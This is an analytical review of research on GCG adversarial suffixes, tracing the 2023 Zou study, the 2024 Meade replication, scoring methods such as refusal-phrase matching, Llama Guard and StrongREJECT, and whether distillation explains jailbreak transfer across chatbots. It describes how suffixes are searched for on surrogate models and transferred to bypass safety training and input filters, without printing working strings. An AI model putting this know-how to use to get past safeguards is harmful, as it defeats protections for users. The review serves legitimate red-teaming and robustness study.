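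Zou and colleagues suggested that a content filter might partly explain the low rates on Claude. Anthropic's chat website appeared to check the user's text before the model received it, and in many cases the model then produced nothing. Some of the failures may therefore reflect the filter rather than the model's training. The researchers doubted that such a filter would work for long, because their handwritten exchange seemed to get around it and attackers had defeated similar detectors for images.

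The filter probably had little effect on the rates in the table, however. The researchers noted that it was absent from the API, which programmers use to send text directly to the model. They also set Claude's temperature to zero, which is possible through the API but not in an ordinary chat window. This suggests that the Claude rates came from the API, in which case Claude 2 resisted the suffixes without the filter.

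### Disclosure

Before publishing, Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Metz (2023) reported in the *New York Times* on the day of release that the researchers had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about their methods earlier that week. OpenAI thanked them for the disclosure, Anthropic said it was looking for ways to block such attacks, and Google said it would keep improving Bard's safeguards.

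Zou and colleagues released their code but held back some of the suffixes. On the project's website, they defended publishing the method in full, arguing that it was simple and close to published techniques, so any determined team would have found it. They also argued that publication added little harm for the time being because handwritten jailbreaks were already widely available. They expected the risk to grow as companies gave language models more autonomy, and they wanted the weakness to be known before then.

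The researchers also correctly expected some of the exact strings to stop working. WIRED reported in August 2023 that all three companies had blocked the published attacks but had not found a general way to block attacks of this kind. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, sent the magazine some new strings that worked on ChatGPT.

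## Did the transfer hold when others repeated it and scored it more strictly?

*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) repeated the experiment on a larger scale and confirmed part of the result. Its new GCG suffixes worked on GPT-3.5 about as well as the 2023 ones had, but they barely worked on GPT-4 and had no effect on several open models whose developers had put serious effort into safety training. The paper was first titled *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* ("trigger" is another word for an adversarial suffix).

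### Thirteen open models

Zou and colleagues' best-known results came from closed chatbots, which outsiders cannot examine. Meade and colleagues concentrated on 13 open models. Developers had used preference optimization to make six of these models safer: two sizes of Meta's Llama-2-Chat, two sizes of Google's Gemma, and the alpha and beta versions of Starling-7B. Meade and colleagues class the other seven as models that learned from example responses alone: two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco, plus Koala-7B, MPT-7B-Chat and OpenChat-3.5-7B.

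They ran GCG on three sets of surrogates from the 2023 work: Vicuna-7B alone, both Vicuna models, and both Vicuna models plus the two Guanaco models. Because GCG is partly random, they ran three searches per set and reported the average.

They also scored the responses more strictly. They used Llama Guard, a language model that labels text as harmful or harmless, instead of the list of refusal phrases. They also reported the gain, which is the success rate with the suffix minus the success rate without it, counting negative gains as zero. Koala-7B, for example, gave harmful answers to 32% of the requests with no suffix, so a success rate of 40% would mean that the suffix had added only eight points. Each average covers 75 responses (three suffixes, each tested on 25 requests), so a gain of 1.3 points amounts to one extra harmful response.

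The 25 requests came from a version of AdvBench that other researchers had edited for variety, because 25 of the original requests mention a bomb. Each search ran for up to 24 hours and averaged about 1,730 steps, compared with 500 in 2023. Meade and colleagues also used newer Vicuna models, version 1.5, which are based on Llama 2.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

These are the average gains on OpenAI's models, in percentage points:

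| Surrogates | GPT-3.5, Llama Guard | GPT-3.5, refusal phrases | GPT-4, Llama Guard | GPT-4, refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 4.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Guanaco-7B | 22.7 | 26.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Both Vicuna models | 37.3 | 48.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Both Vicuna and both Guanaco models | 46.7 | 42.7 | 1.3 | 2.7 |

The last two rows for GPT-3.5 are close to the 2023 results, in which the better of two Vicuna suffixes worked on 34.3% of requests and the suffix from all four surrogates worked on 47.4%. Some of the similarity must be coincidence, because the two groups used different requests, judges and versions of Vicuna. Meade and colleagues also tested their suffixes on the same requests they had used in the search, while Zou and colleagues used new ones. Still, suffixes from six new searches transferred substantially on average, so the original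 result on GPT-3.5 probably did not depend on one or two lucky suffixes.

Suffixes from a single Vicuna model had almost no effect on GPT-3.5. Those from Guanaco-7B did much better, although Guanaco's training data were supposed to contain no ChatGPT text. This is some evidence against the idea that transfer comes from imitating ChatGPT. But the result is based on three searches, and a gain of 22.7 points could come entirely from one suffix that worked on 17 of the 25 requests.

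In 2023, single suffixes had worked on roughly a third of requests to GPT-4, but in Meade and colleagues' tests they barely raised the success rate. Meade and colleagues did not draw strong conclusions from their results on either closed model. OpenAI might have patched the models against such suffixes without announcing it, and outsiders don't know what filters or hidden instructions surround a commercial model. The near-zero gain therefore doesn't show whether transfer to GPT-4 was always fragile or OpenAI had fixed the weakness by then.

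### Models trained on comparisons

Open models can't change without researchers noticing, so the results on them are easier to interpret. On five of the six preference-optimized models, the average gain was zero for all three sets of surrogates. On the sixth, Starling-alpha, it was between 1.3 and 2.7 points. The choice of judge matters little here, since the gains on the Llama 2 and Gemma models never exceeded 5.3 points when Meade and colleagues scored the responses by refusal phrases.

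Suffixes also failed to transfer between closely related models, so sharing a base model is evidently not enough. Suffixes optimized on Llama-2-7B-Chat gained 29.3 points on that model and nothing on Llama-2-13B-Chat. Those optimized on the larger model gained only 4.0 points on it and nothing on the smaller one. Vicuna 1.5 is also built on Llama 2, but suffixes optimized on it never worked on either size of Llama-2-Chat.

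Vicuna showed the same failure between sizes, so Meta's safety training may not be the cause. Suffixes optimized on Vicuna-7B gained 65.3 points on that model but only 2.7 on Vicuna-13B. Suffixes optimized on Vicuna-13B gained 41.3 points on that model and none on Vicuna-7B. When the search used both sizes at once, its suffixes gained 66.7 and 72.0 points on the two models. They also gained 37.3 points on GPT-3.5, where suffixes from a single size had gained almost nothing. This fits Zou and colleagues' reason for adding up losses from several models.

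The paper's appendix also contains exceptions that its main text doesn't discuss. Suffixes optimized on OpenChat-3.5 gained 54.7 points on Starling-alpha, more than the 40.0 points gained by suffixes optimized directly on Starling-alpha. Starling-alpha was made by training OpenChat-3.5 further with preference optimization, which did not remove the weaknesses the two models shared. The same suffixes gained nothing on Starling-beta, a later version.

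Starling-beta was also an unusually good surrogate. Its suffixes gained 28.0 points on GPT-3.5 and at least 24 points on six of the other 12 open models. Meade and colleagues call transfer inconsistent when suffixes from one set of surrogates fail to transfer to a majority of other models. Six of 12 is just short of a majority, so an attack could work on nearly half of all chatbots and still count as inconsistent.

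### Is preference optimization the reason?

Meade and colleagues argue that training on example responses teaches a model to refuse without making its refusals hard to break. Part of their evidence comes from running GCG directly on each model. After 100 steps, the suffixes had raised the attack success rate by at least 40 points on five models trained only on example responses, but not at all on Llama-2-7B-Chat or Starling-beta. One of the five was an imitation of Llama-2-7B-Chat that Meade and colleagues trained.

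After a full 24 hours of searching, the results for the two groups overlap. Average gains ranged from 4.0 to 50.7 points on the preference-optimized models and from 40.0 to 65.3 points on six of the models trained only on examples. The 50.7-point gain was on Gemma-2B, which was easier to attack than Vicuna-13B. Transfer separates the groups better than direct attack does, but not perfectly. The Vicuna and Guanaco suffixes gained less than ten points on OpenChat-3.5, even though it had no preference optimization for safety.

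The suffixes transferred to GPT-3.5 even though OpenAI trained it with human preferences, the same kind of training Llama-2-Chat received.

The models also differ in size, base model and training data, and human testers had spent a lot of time attacking some of the preference-optimized ones before release. To isolate the effect of the training method, Meade and colleagues trained two copies of a small model with 1.3 billion weights on the same dataset. One copy learned from example responses, and the other learned from comparisons between responses through direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one without training a separate scoring model.

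With no suffix, the DPO copy gave harmful answers to 2.8% of requests on average across five benchmarks, compared with 8.3% for the other copy. Under attack, GCG broke both about equally fast and equally often. Meade and colleagues suspect that the model or the dataset was too small for DPO to work properly, and they accept that factors such as data and scale may also matter. They may be right, but this was their only controlled comparison of the two methods, and it showed no advantage for preference optimization against GCG. A safer conclusion is that companies that used preference optimization in 2023 and 2024 often released models that were hard to attack with GCG, for reasons that could include the testing, the data and the money they spent.

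### Same responses, different scores

A harmful answer and a refusal are easy to tell apart, but a suffix made of gibberish produces many responses that are neither.

Matching refusal phrases takes the least effort of any way to judge replies. It counts off-topic replies as successes, and it can also count harmful answers as refusals. The list in the 2023 code includes the words "illegal" and "unethical", so a detailed harmful answer that ends by warning that the act is illegal counts as a refusal.

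A person reading the responses can spot both mistakes, but this is slow and requires a rule for scoring partial answers. Classifier models such as Llama Guard, which are used instead, can detect a harmful answer surrounded by disclaimers but don't necessarily check that it answers the request. Meade and colleagues acknowledge that Llama Guard flags toxic language even when it is unrelated to the question. They also cut responses off after 64 tokens, roughly 50 English words, so Llama Guard scored only their openings. A model that began to comply and then refused might still have counted as jailbroken.

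None of these judges measures whether an answer would be any use. Alexandra Souly and colleagues designed StrongREJECT in 2024 to measure that. A language model reads the request and the response and decides whether the model refused. It then rates how specific and how convincing the response is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

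where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A vague answer gets a low score instead of counting as a full success.

Suppose the model that refuses to write poems gets ten requests for poems, each with a suffix attached. Three judges then score the same ten responses:

| Responses | No refusal phrase | Contains a poem | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 refusals | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 strings of nonsense | 2 | 0 | 0 |
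| 2 good poems | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 good poem that begins "I'm sorry if the rhymes are weak" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 feeble couplets, rated 2 out of 5 on both scales | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| **Success rate** | **60%** | **50%** | **35%** |

The attack is the same in every column. A rating of 2 out of 5 becomes 0.25 after rescaling, so each weak couplet adds 0.25 to the last column. The first two rates are similar, but their scoring methods agree on only four of the six responses that the phrase list counts as successes.

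Real judges can disagree by much more. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models*, compared GCG with the simple trick of instructing the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. They used all 520 harmful requests in their copy of AdvBench and scored the responses once by refusal phrases and once with another language model as the judge. These are the success rates, in percent:

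| Model attacked | GCG, refusal phrases | Instruction, refusal phrases | GCG, model as judge | Instruction, model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 73.5 | 28.3 | 76.9 | 87.3 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 62.5 | 56.4 | 21.0 | 54.2 |
| Marcoroni-7B | 95.4 | 82.3 | 49.6 | 64.0 |
| A fine-tuned Llama-2-7B | 94.8 | 80.8 | 40.6 | 23.7 |

GCG beat the simple instruction on all four models when responses were scored by matching refusal phrases, but lost on three of them when a language model judged the responses. Zhang and colleagues noticed that models often gave a harmful answer together with a disclaimer. Phrase matching can count such an answer as a refusal, which would explain the instruction's score of 28.3% on Vicuna. The researchers also suggest that a GCG suffix makes refusal words less likely. If so, phrase matching favors GCG in particular, because it counts a response as a success when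 those words are absent.

Scoring affected the transfer results too. Suffixes from Starling-beta gained 28.0 points on GPT-3.5 when scored with Llama Guard and 54.7 when scored with the phrase list. Later benchmarks, including HarmBench and JailbreakBench, set a standard judge so that results from different papers would be comparable.

### Was it the models or the method?

Meade and colleagues repeated part of the 2023 experiment with its original settings to check that their code worked. They ran three searches of 500 steps on the two Vicuna and two Guanaco models and tested the resulting suffixes on 388 new requests. They scored the responses by checking for refusal phrases and reported results for the best of the three suffixes. The best suffix worked on 87.6% of requests to MPT-7B-Chat, which the searches had not used, compared with 65.3% in Zou and colleagues' test. No suffix worked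 on any request to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model to which Zou and colleagues had not reported transfer.

Meade and colleagues conclude that their results differ from the earlier paper's because they tested more models, not because of differences in set-up or scoring. This is convincing for Llama-2-7B-Chat, where the result is zero either way. It is less convincing for MPT-7B-Chat, where something in the set-up made a large difference. In Meade and colleagues' main experiment, suffixes from the same four surrogates gained less than 40 points on average, less than half of the 87.6% they got with the original settings.

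Several things changed at once, so it is hard to say which one was responsible. Reporting an average instead of the best of three lowers the score, as does subtracting the success rate without a suffix. The longer searches may also have lowered it because they may overfit, as Zou and colleagues suspected, though Meade and colleagues present 24 hours of computing as more than an ordinary attacker could manage, which would make their test favor the attack.

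Meade and colleagues also tried two other attacks with Vicuna as the surrogate: the genetic version of AutoDAN, by Liu, Xu and colleagues, and BEAST, which builds a suffix token by token from words the model itself considers likely. Neither transferred consistently, and both did especially badly on the preference-optimized models. However, the attacks were weak even on the surrogate, so these results give little information about transfer. BEAST's inventors had reported that it worked on 95% of the requests used in the search on Vicuna-7B, but Meade and colleagues got 33%.

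### Good runs and bad runs

Averages over three searches don't show how much the results vary from one search to the next. In one test, Meade and colleagues optimized three suffixes on both sizes of Llama-2-Chat together. Two of the suffixes never produced a harmful response from either model, so the average gains of 18.7 points on the 7B model and 12.0 on the larger one imply that the third suffix worked on 14 of the 25 requests to the 7B model and nine of the 25 to the larger one. An attacker who ran the search once would most likely have concluded that the method doesn't work on Llama-2-Chat, but one who ran it three times would have had a suffix that worked on more than half the requests to the 7B model.

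Researchers who reuse published suffixes can be misled in a similar way. One group at first reported that GCG suffixes worked on only about 3% of requests to Vicuna-13B, a model on which Zou and colleagues had reported more than 95%. The group found that its rate was low because it had copied existing suffixes, trusting that they would transfer, instead of running the search on its own model and requests. The cause was not a stricter definition of success, as a reader had suspected. Once the group optimized a suffix for each request, GCG did about as well as other effective attacks.

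This variation is also the best defense of the 2023 paper. Zou and colleagues showed that particular suffixes worked on particular closed models, and failed searches elsewhere don't disprove that. Meade and colleagues agree that transferable suffixes may exist even for the preference-optimized models, but they dispute that GCG finds them reliably, meaning in most runs. Researchers still treat transfer as real. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* calls it "surprising and empirically well-established" and sets out to explain when it happens.

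## Does the 2023 pattern of results point to distillation?

Zou and colleagues suggested that the attack worked so well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations, which makes it in some sense a distilled ChatGPT. They wrote that attacks on image classifiers transfer better between distilled models. If the same is true of language models, a suffix optimized on Vicuna should work better on GPT-3.5, which probably produced most of those conversations, than on any other commercial model.

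They offered this as a hypothesis and cited no study for the claim about images. Research on image classifiers does support the claim, although the effect is often small. The 2023 results support the hypothesis only weakly, because GPT-3.5's lead over the other models disappears when the suffix comes from Vicuna alone.

### What image classifiers inherit

An attack on an image classifier changes a picture slightly to push it across the boundary between two labels. Goodfellow's *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) points out that attackers who train their own model on their own data depend partly on luck for the picture to fool the target model too. They can instead train their model to mimic the target's outputs, hoping that its boundaries end up in the same places.

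Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, tested whether images altered to fool one model are more likely to fool models trained to imitate it. They trained a large image classifier, the teacher, and several smaller students on the same photographs. One student learned only from the correct labels, while the distilled students also learned to match the teacher's outputs or internal features. The researchers then altered 5,000 photographs to fool the teacher, succeeded with about 85% of them, and showed those to the students. These photographs fooled the student trained only on labels 44.2% of the time and the distilled students between 48% and 52% of the time, so imitation added only about four to eight percentage points.

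A control experiment showed that the distilled students had picked up weaknesses specific to their teacher, rather than becoming easier to fool in general. Pictures designed to fool an unrelated network fooled the distilled and independent students about equally often. But students picked up their teacher's weaknesses only when the two had similar designs. When the teacher was a transformer, the type of network used in chatbots, and the student was an older type, distillation made no difference. That limit probably doesn't affect Vicuna, since it and the GPT models are all transformers.

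Ojha and colleagues developed attacks on the teacher and tested them on the student, whereas an attack developed on Vicuna has to transfer from student to teacher. *Can't Steal?* (2022) tested transfer in that direction. Attacks developed on a copy of the target reduced the target's accuracy to 20.3%, compared with 24.6% for attacks developed on an ordinary model. However, the ordinary model was a poor baseline because it was trained to read house numbers, while the target classified animals and vehicles. Attacks developed on a model with more relevant training might have worked better, even if that model didn't imitate the target.

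*Black-Box Dissector* (Wang et al., 2021) compared copies of one target made by different methods. Its own method produced closer copies, and attacks developed on them succeeded more often than attacks developed on the others, by about 5 to 16 percentage points. The copy's design also mattered, since attacks from one competing method worked 61% of the time when the copy had one design and 16% of the time when it had another. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022) found large differences in transfer without distillation. It tested attacks between 69 image classifiers, leaving out any that developers had distilled, and the basic type of network explained more of the variation than any of the other 12 design features considered.

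The largest inherited effect comes from research on detecting stolen models. In *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019) trained 18 copies of a classifier and 18 independent models, then searched for pictures that would fool the copies but not the independent models. When tested on new models, pictures with very small changes fooled copies 85% of the time and independent models 42% of the time. With larger changes, the rates were 98% and 75%.

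So a copy can inherit many specific weaknesses, but Lukas and colleagues had to look for them. When they tested pictures from an earlier method that did not search for a difference between copies and independent models, the success rates were 17.6% on copies and 16.3% on independent models. The suffix search likewise does not look for this difference. It minimizes the loss on Vicuna and cannot select for weaknesses that Vicuna shares with ChatGPT over those it does not share.

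One test by Lukas and colleagues resembles the making of Vicuna more closely than the others do. They took a classifier already trained on other pictures and fine-tuned it on the original model's labels, instead of training a copy from scratch. When they used pictures from the original's own training set, the copy no longer shared enough of the original's weaknesses for the test to recognize it. They suspect that the classifier learned the task so quickly that it received too few updates to pick up the weaknesses. When they used pictures from a different dataset, the weaknesses did carry over. Vicuna was also a pretrained model that was fine-tuned briefly, so either result could apply to it.

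Close agreement on ordinary inputs is also a poor guide to shared weaknesses. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that copies of a clothing-image classifier matched the original on about 93% of normal test images, but on only 65% to 74% of images altered to attack the original. Likewise, Vicuna may resemble ChatGPT less under attack than its ChatGPT-like style suggests.

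Most of these copies were also trained on more informative outputs than Vicuna was. A classifier can return a probability for every label, and these probabilities indicate how close each picture is to a boundary between labels. *Model Mimic Attack* (2024) uses them to construct attacks that provably transfer to the teacher, under stated assumptions. Vicuna's developers had only the text of ChatGPT's responses. The image research therefore makes an inherited weakness plausible, but gives no reason to expect that such a weakness accounts for most of the transfer from Vicuna.

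### GPT-3.5's lead

In the ensemble row of the 2023 results, the order of the attack success rates seems to fit the distillation hypothesis. The rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4, which OpenAI released too late for its outputs to make up much of Vicuna's training data. On Claude-2, which comes from another company, the rate was only 2.1%.

The results fit distillation only partly. The paper's abstract describes the attack as much more successful against "the GPT-based models", but this is true only of GPT-3.5. GPT-4's ensemble success rate is slightly below Claude-1's 47.9% and well below PaLM-2's 66.0%.

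Researchers still tend to summarize the experiment by its ensemble rates. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), for example, gives transfer rates of over 45% for Claude-1 and GPT-4 and over 85% for GPT-3.5. These rates combine suffixes from different surrogates. Separating them shows where GPT-3.5's lead comes from:

| What the model received | GPT-3.5 | Highest rate on another model | GPT-3.5's lead, in points |
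|---|---|---|---|
| One suffix, from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% (GPT-4) | −0.2 |
| One suffix, from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 37.6% (Claude-1) | 9.8 |
| Three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 38.4% (Claude-1) | 41.2 |
| Any of the four worked | 86.6% | 66.0% (PaLM-2) | 20.6 |

GPT-3.5 has no lead in the top row, where every surrogate is an imitation of ChatGPT. The lead should be clearest there if Vicuna is a good surrogate for GPT-3.5 because it imitates ChatGPT. A moderate lead appears after the search adds Guanaco, whose training data were supposed to contain no ChatGPT text, and a large one appears only with the joined suffix or the ensemble.

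The tie between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the top row is slightly misleading, because GPT-4 answered more of the requests without any suffix. Compared with plain requests, the suffix raised the rate by 32.5 points on GPT-3.5 and 26.5 on GPT-4. This six-point difference favors the hypothesis, but a different suffix could easily reverse it. Adding Guanaco to the search moved the two models' rates by 13 and 5 points in opposite directions.

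It is also unclear whether the hypothesis predicts a difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI made both, and it may have used similar examples to teach them to refuse. In that case, Vicuna could have learned a style of refusal that both models share, and suffixes optimized on Vicuna should work on both. The hypothesis is consistent with similar success rates on the two models or a higher rate on GPT-3.5, so comparing them doesn't test it very well.

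PaLM-2 should be a better test, because it comes from Google and Vicuna's developers did not train on its outputs. Its rate in the top row was 31.7%, almost as high as GPT-3.5's. But PaLM-2 had eight chances to comply with each request, so the share of its individual responses that complied could be anywhere from 4.0% to 31.7%. GPT-3.5's rate would be about 30 points higher at the lower end of that range, roughly as the hypothesis predicts, but less than three points higher at the upper end.

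### Claude-1 and Guanaco

The Vicuna suffix worked on only 2.6% of requests to Claude-1, which fits the hypothesis, since Vicuna did not imitate Claude. But the suffix from the search that included Guanaco worked on 37.6%. According to *QLoRA*, Guanaco was trained on OASST1, the dataset that volunteers wrote. OASST1 contains no known Claude output. A suffix can therefore transfer to a commercial model at a high rate even when none of the surrogates is known to have imitated that model.

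However, according to a figure caption in the 2023 paper, suffixes optimized on "LLaMA models finetuned on Claude outputs" had a higher average success rate on closed models than suffixes from other surrogates. The caption does not name the fine-tuned models, but it may refer to Guanaco, the only surrogate besides Vicuna in the description of the main transfer experiment. If so, the caption conflicts with *QLoRA*. If Zou and colleagues did use a separate imitation of Claude, an average over several targets still can't show whether its suffixes worked best on Claude.

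If attacks optimized on Vicuna work especially well against ChatGPT because Vicuna imitates it, then adding Guanaco, which was not trained on ChatGPT data, to the search should help most against other companies' models. The success rate did rise more on Claude-1 (35.0 points) than on GPT-3.5 (13.1 points), but it rose less on PaLM-2 (4.4 points) and Claude-2 (1.8 points). Only one search included Guanaco, and the Vicuna rates are the better of two runs, so much of this variation could be due to chance.

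Claude-2's resistance to the attack is weaker evidence for distillation than it seems. The suffix that worked on 146 of 388 requests to Claude-1 worked on seven requests to Claude-2. Anthropic made both models, and Vicuna imitated neither, so Vicuna's imitation of ChatGPT cannot explain this difference of 36 percentage points. Something other than imitation can therefore produce gaps between targets as large as most of GPT-3.5's leads in attack success rate.

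### Other differences between the targets

Safety training is the obvious candidate explanation. A model trained more thoroughly to refuse should resist suffixes from any surrogate, as well as handwritten jailbreaks. Claude-2 fits this pattern, but Claude-1 does not, because its attack success rate depended heavily on which suffix it received. Refusing plain requests is also not a reliable sign of resistance, since PaLM-2 refused all of them but the suffixes worked on it far more often than on Claude-2.

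An input filter, like the one on Claude's chat website, would have a similar effect. It should block gibberish suffixes whichever surrogate they came from, often returning an empty reply. The attacks succeeded 37.6% of the time in the tests on Claude-1, so no filter caught every suffix there. OpenAI or Google could have run filters without announcing them, which would lower the attack success rates on their models and hide part of any advantage from imitation.

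Differences in sampling bias the comparison against the distillation hypothesis, because the extra responses raise only PaLM-2's attack success rate. GPT-3.5's true lead over PaLM-2 is therefore probably larger than the published gap.

Models also differ in how they respond to a garbled prompt. A model that cannot work out what the user wants will probably ask for clarification, and do so more often as the suffix gets longer. With the joined suffix, GPT-4 asked for clarification more often, while GPT-3.5 complied more often, and the gap between them grew from 18 points to 55. This difference explains part of the 55-point gap, GPT-3.5's largest lead, and does not depend on how Vicuna was trained.

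Finally, all of these models learned from large amounts of web text, and they may have acquired similar weaknesses from it. Attacks should then transfer to some extent to every target, including ones that no surrogate had imitated. Because the attack worked at all on Bard and Claude, Zou and colleagues suggested that some transfer might be normal between language models "trained on any similar sources".

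The web text may also have included ChatGPT's own answers, which users had been posting online since late 2022. A company that collected web pages after that date could have unintentionally trained its model partly on ChatGPT's output. Vicuna and that company's model would then both have learned from ChatGPT. If this happened, jailbreaks should transfer better to targets trained on more ChatGPT text, and GPT-3.5's lead should be smaller. PaLM-2's high rate would also no longer count against distillation. The experiment did not measure how much ChatGPT text was in each target's training data.

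Imitation could even make a surrogate more useful for attacking models outside its teacher's family. *Teach Me to Trick* (Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri, 2025) trained a small image classifier to imitate two larger ones, then used it to attack a third it had not imitated. The attacks worked about as well as those generated with an ensemble of models, and took as little as a sixth of the time to generate. If Vicuna gained something similar from ChatGPT, its suffixes would work better on every commercial model, and comparing GPT-3.5 with the others would not reveal the benefit.

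### Separating imitation from everything else

Five targets are too few to separate the possible causes. GPT-3.5 is the only one that Vicuna clearly imitated, so any other trait that sets GPT-3.5 apart, such as weaker safety training or a tendency to follow garbled instructions, could also explain why attacks on it had the highest success rate. If imitation had no effect and the order of the targets were arbitrary, GPT-3.5 would still come first one time in five. Testing more requests would make each success rate more precise, but it would not remove the other differences between the models.

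A better experiment changes the surrogate and keeps the target the same. Zou and colleagues proposed making distilled versions of Claude, GPT-4 and other models, then checking whether the attack succeeds more often. An increase would be encouraging but ambiguous, because the new surrogate might just be better in general. Testing two surrogates on both teachers solves this problem. Suppose researchers fine-tune one copy of LLaMA on GPT-3.5's answers and another on Claude-1's answers to the same questions, and get these invented success rates:

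| Surrogate | Tested on GPT-3.5 | Tested on Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 50% | 20% |
| Trained on Claude-1's answers | 40% | 30% |

Both surrogates do better on GPT-3.5, so it is the easier target. But each surrogate beats the other by ten points on the model it imitated. The effect of matching surrogate to target is the difference between the two columns' differences:

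(50 − 40) − (20 − 30) = 20 points

If the rate in the bottom right were 10% instead of 30%, the surrogate trained on GPT-3.5's answers would be ten points better on both targets. The calculation would then give (50 − 40) − (20 − 10) = 0, which would mean that one surrogate was better overall and that imitating a particular teacher had added nothing. An easy target raises both rates in a column, and an input filter lowers both. These effects cancel out as long as they are equal for the two surrogates.

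Such an experiment would need the same number of responses from each target and, because individual suffixes vary so much, several searches per surrogate. A third copy of LLaMA, trained on answers that people wrote to the same questions, would help show whether the teacher matters or whether any training in how to refuse is enough. The 2023 searches came closest to this design by using Vicuna and Guanaco, but those models learned from different questions as well as different answers, and no search used Guanaco without Vicuna. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports a more controlled test, in which jailbreaks transferred better after the surrogate had learned from the target's answers to harmless requests.

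## What happens to transfer when a surrogate is deliberately trained on a target's outputs?

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) trained three open chatbots on the harmless answers of three others. They first reported this distillation experiment in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, a later version of *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. Transfer improved after the training. This is better evidence for the distillation hypothesis than the 2023 results, because the researchers compared each surrogate with itself before and after the imitation.

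The size of the effect is unclear, though, and the experiment lacks a control that would show whether the effect comes from imitating a particular teacher. Meade and colleagues also found evidence against such an effect in an earlier experiment. They trained an imitation of Llama-2-7B-Chat, and suffixes optimized on the imitation hardly worked on the original.

### Comparing two models from the inside

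Angell and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how a model represents text internally. If so, models with similar representations should be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, and distillation should help an attacker by making the surrogate's representations more like the target's. To test this, they needed to measure how similar two models' representations are.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. These lists can't be compared directly between models, because they may differ in length and the same position may have an unrelated meaning. Angell and colleagues instead compared which prompts each model places close together, a method from Minyoung Huh and colleagues. They ran 10,000 harmless prompts from the Alpaca dataset through each model and recorded the last token's activations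 at a layer about four-fifths of the way through. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts with the closest activations.

Here is a small version with four prompts and one neighbor each:

| Prompt | Nearest prompt in model A | Nearest prompt in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Write a poem about rain | Write a limerick about a cat | Explain why it rains |
| Write a limerick about a cat | Write a poem about rain | Write a poem about rain |
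| Explain why it rains | Explain what cats eat | Write a poem about rain |
| Explain what cats eat | Explain why it rains | Explain why it rains |

Model A pairs the two poems and the two explanations, while model B pairs the two prompts about rain. The models agree on the second and fourth rows. The similarity score is the number of links that both models have, divided by the number that at least one of them has:

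similarity = links in both / links in either = 2 / 6 = 0.33

The score is 0 if the models share no neighbors and 1 if they share all of them. Otherwise, it is lower than the fraction of neighbors they share, which is half in this example. With 100 neighbors chosen from 10,000 prompts, two unrelated models would share about one neighbor per prompt by chance and score about 0.005. The real pairs mostly scored between 0.15 and 0.5.

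Angell and colleagues used harmless prompts so that the score would not depend on how the models refuse. At a talk on the work (Angell, 2026), a listener objected that this might miss what matters, because a model would represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training but respond very differently to harmful ones. Angell replied that harmless prompts make the test harder to pass, so any correlation with jailbreaks would be more impressive. He accepted that someone could construct a counterexample.

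### Twenty models

The study covered 20 open models from Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion weights. The researchers tested each model on 10,329 prompts, made by applying 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests. The strategies included GCG suffixes from earlier work, but most were other techniques, such as role-play, encoded text and persuasive rewording.

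Each model answered each prompt ten times, and GPT-4o-mini used StrongREJECT to score every response for usefulness from 0 to 1. From the ten scores, s₁ to s₁₀, the researchers calculated two numbers:

strength = (s₁ + … + s₁₀) / 10

success = the highest of s₁, …, s₁₀

If one response scores 0.8 and the other nine are refusals, the strength is 0.08 and the success is 0.8. The researchers measured strength on the source model, where the attacker develops the jailbreak, and success on the target. A jailbreak counted as working on the target if its success was at least 0.5, even if the target refused nine times out of ten. Ten responses give a fuller picture than one, because for nearly one prompt in five the ten scores included both a 0 and a 1.

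The researchers then measured how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that worked on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed on the target. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. They calculated AUROC in both directions for each pair of models and averaged the results.

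Prediction was generally better for more similar models. It was also good for some dissimilar pairs, but it was not poor for any highly similar pair. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion weights. The paper gives no correlation coefficient, and in his talk Angell described the overall relationship as loose and said that similarity might be a proxy for something else.

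The AUROC measures how well a jailbreak's strength on the source predicts whether it works on the target, not how many jailbreaks transfer. If only ten of the 10,329 prompts work on a target, and those ten are the strongest on the source, the AUROC is 1 even though almost every jailbreak fails. So the result means that similar models tend to be weak against the same jailbreaks.

The paper also reports 380 pairs of models but has only 190 separate results. It counts each pair of its 20 models twice, once in each direction, although the similarity score is the same both ways and the AUROC is an average of the two directions. The tighter relationship among models with at least 14 billion weights is based on only 15 pairs, because only six models are that large. Three of those six are versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights.

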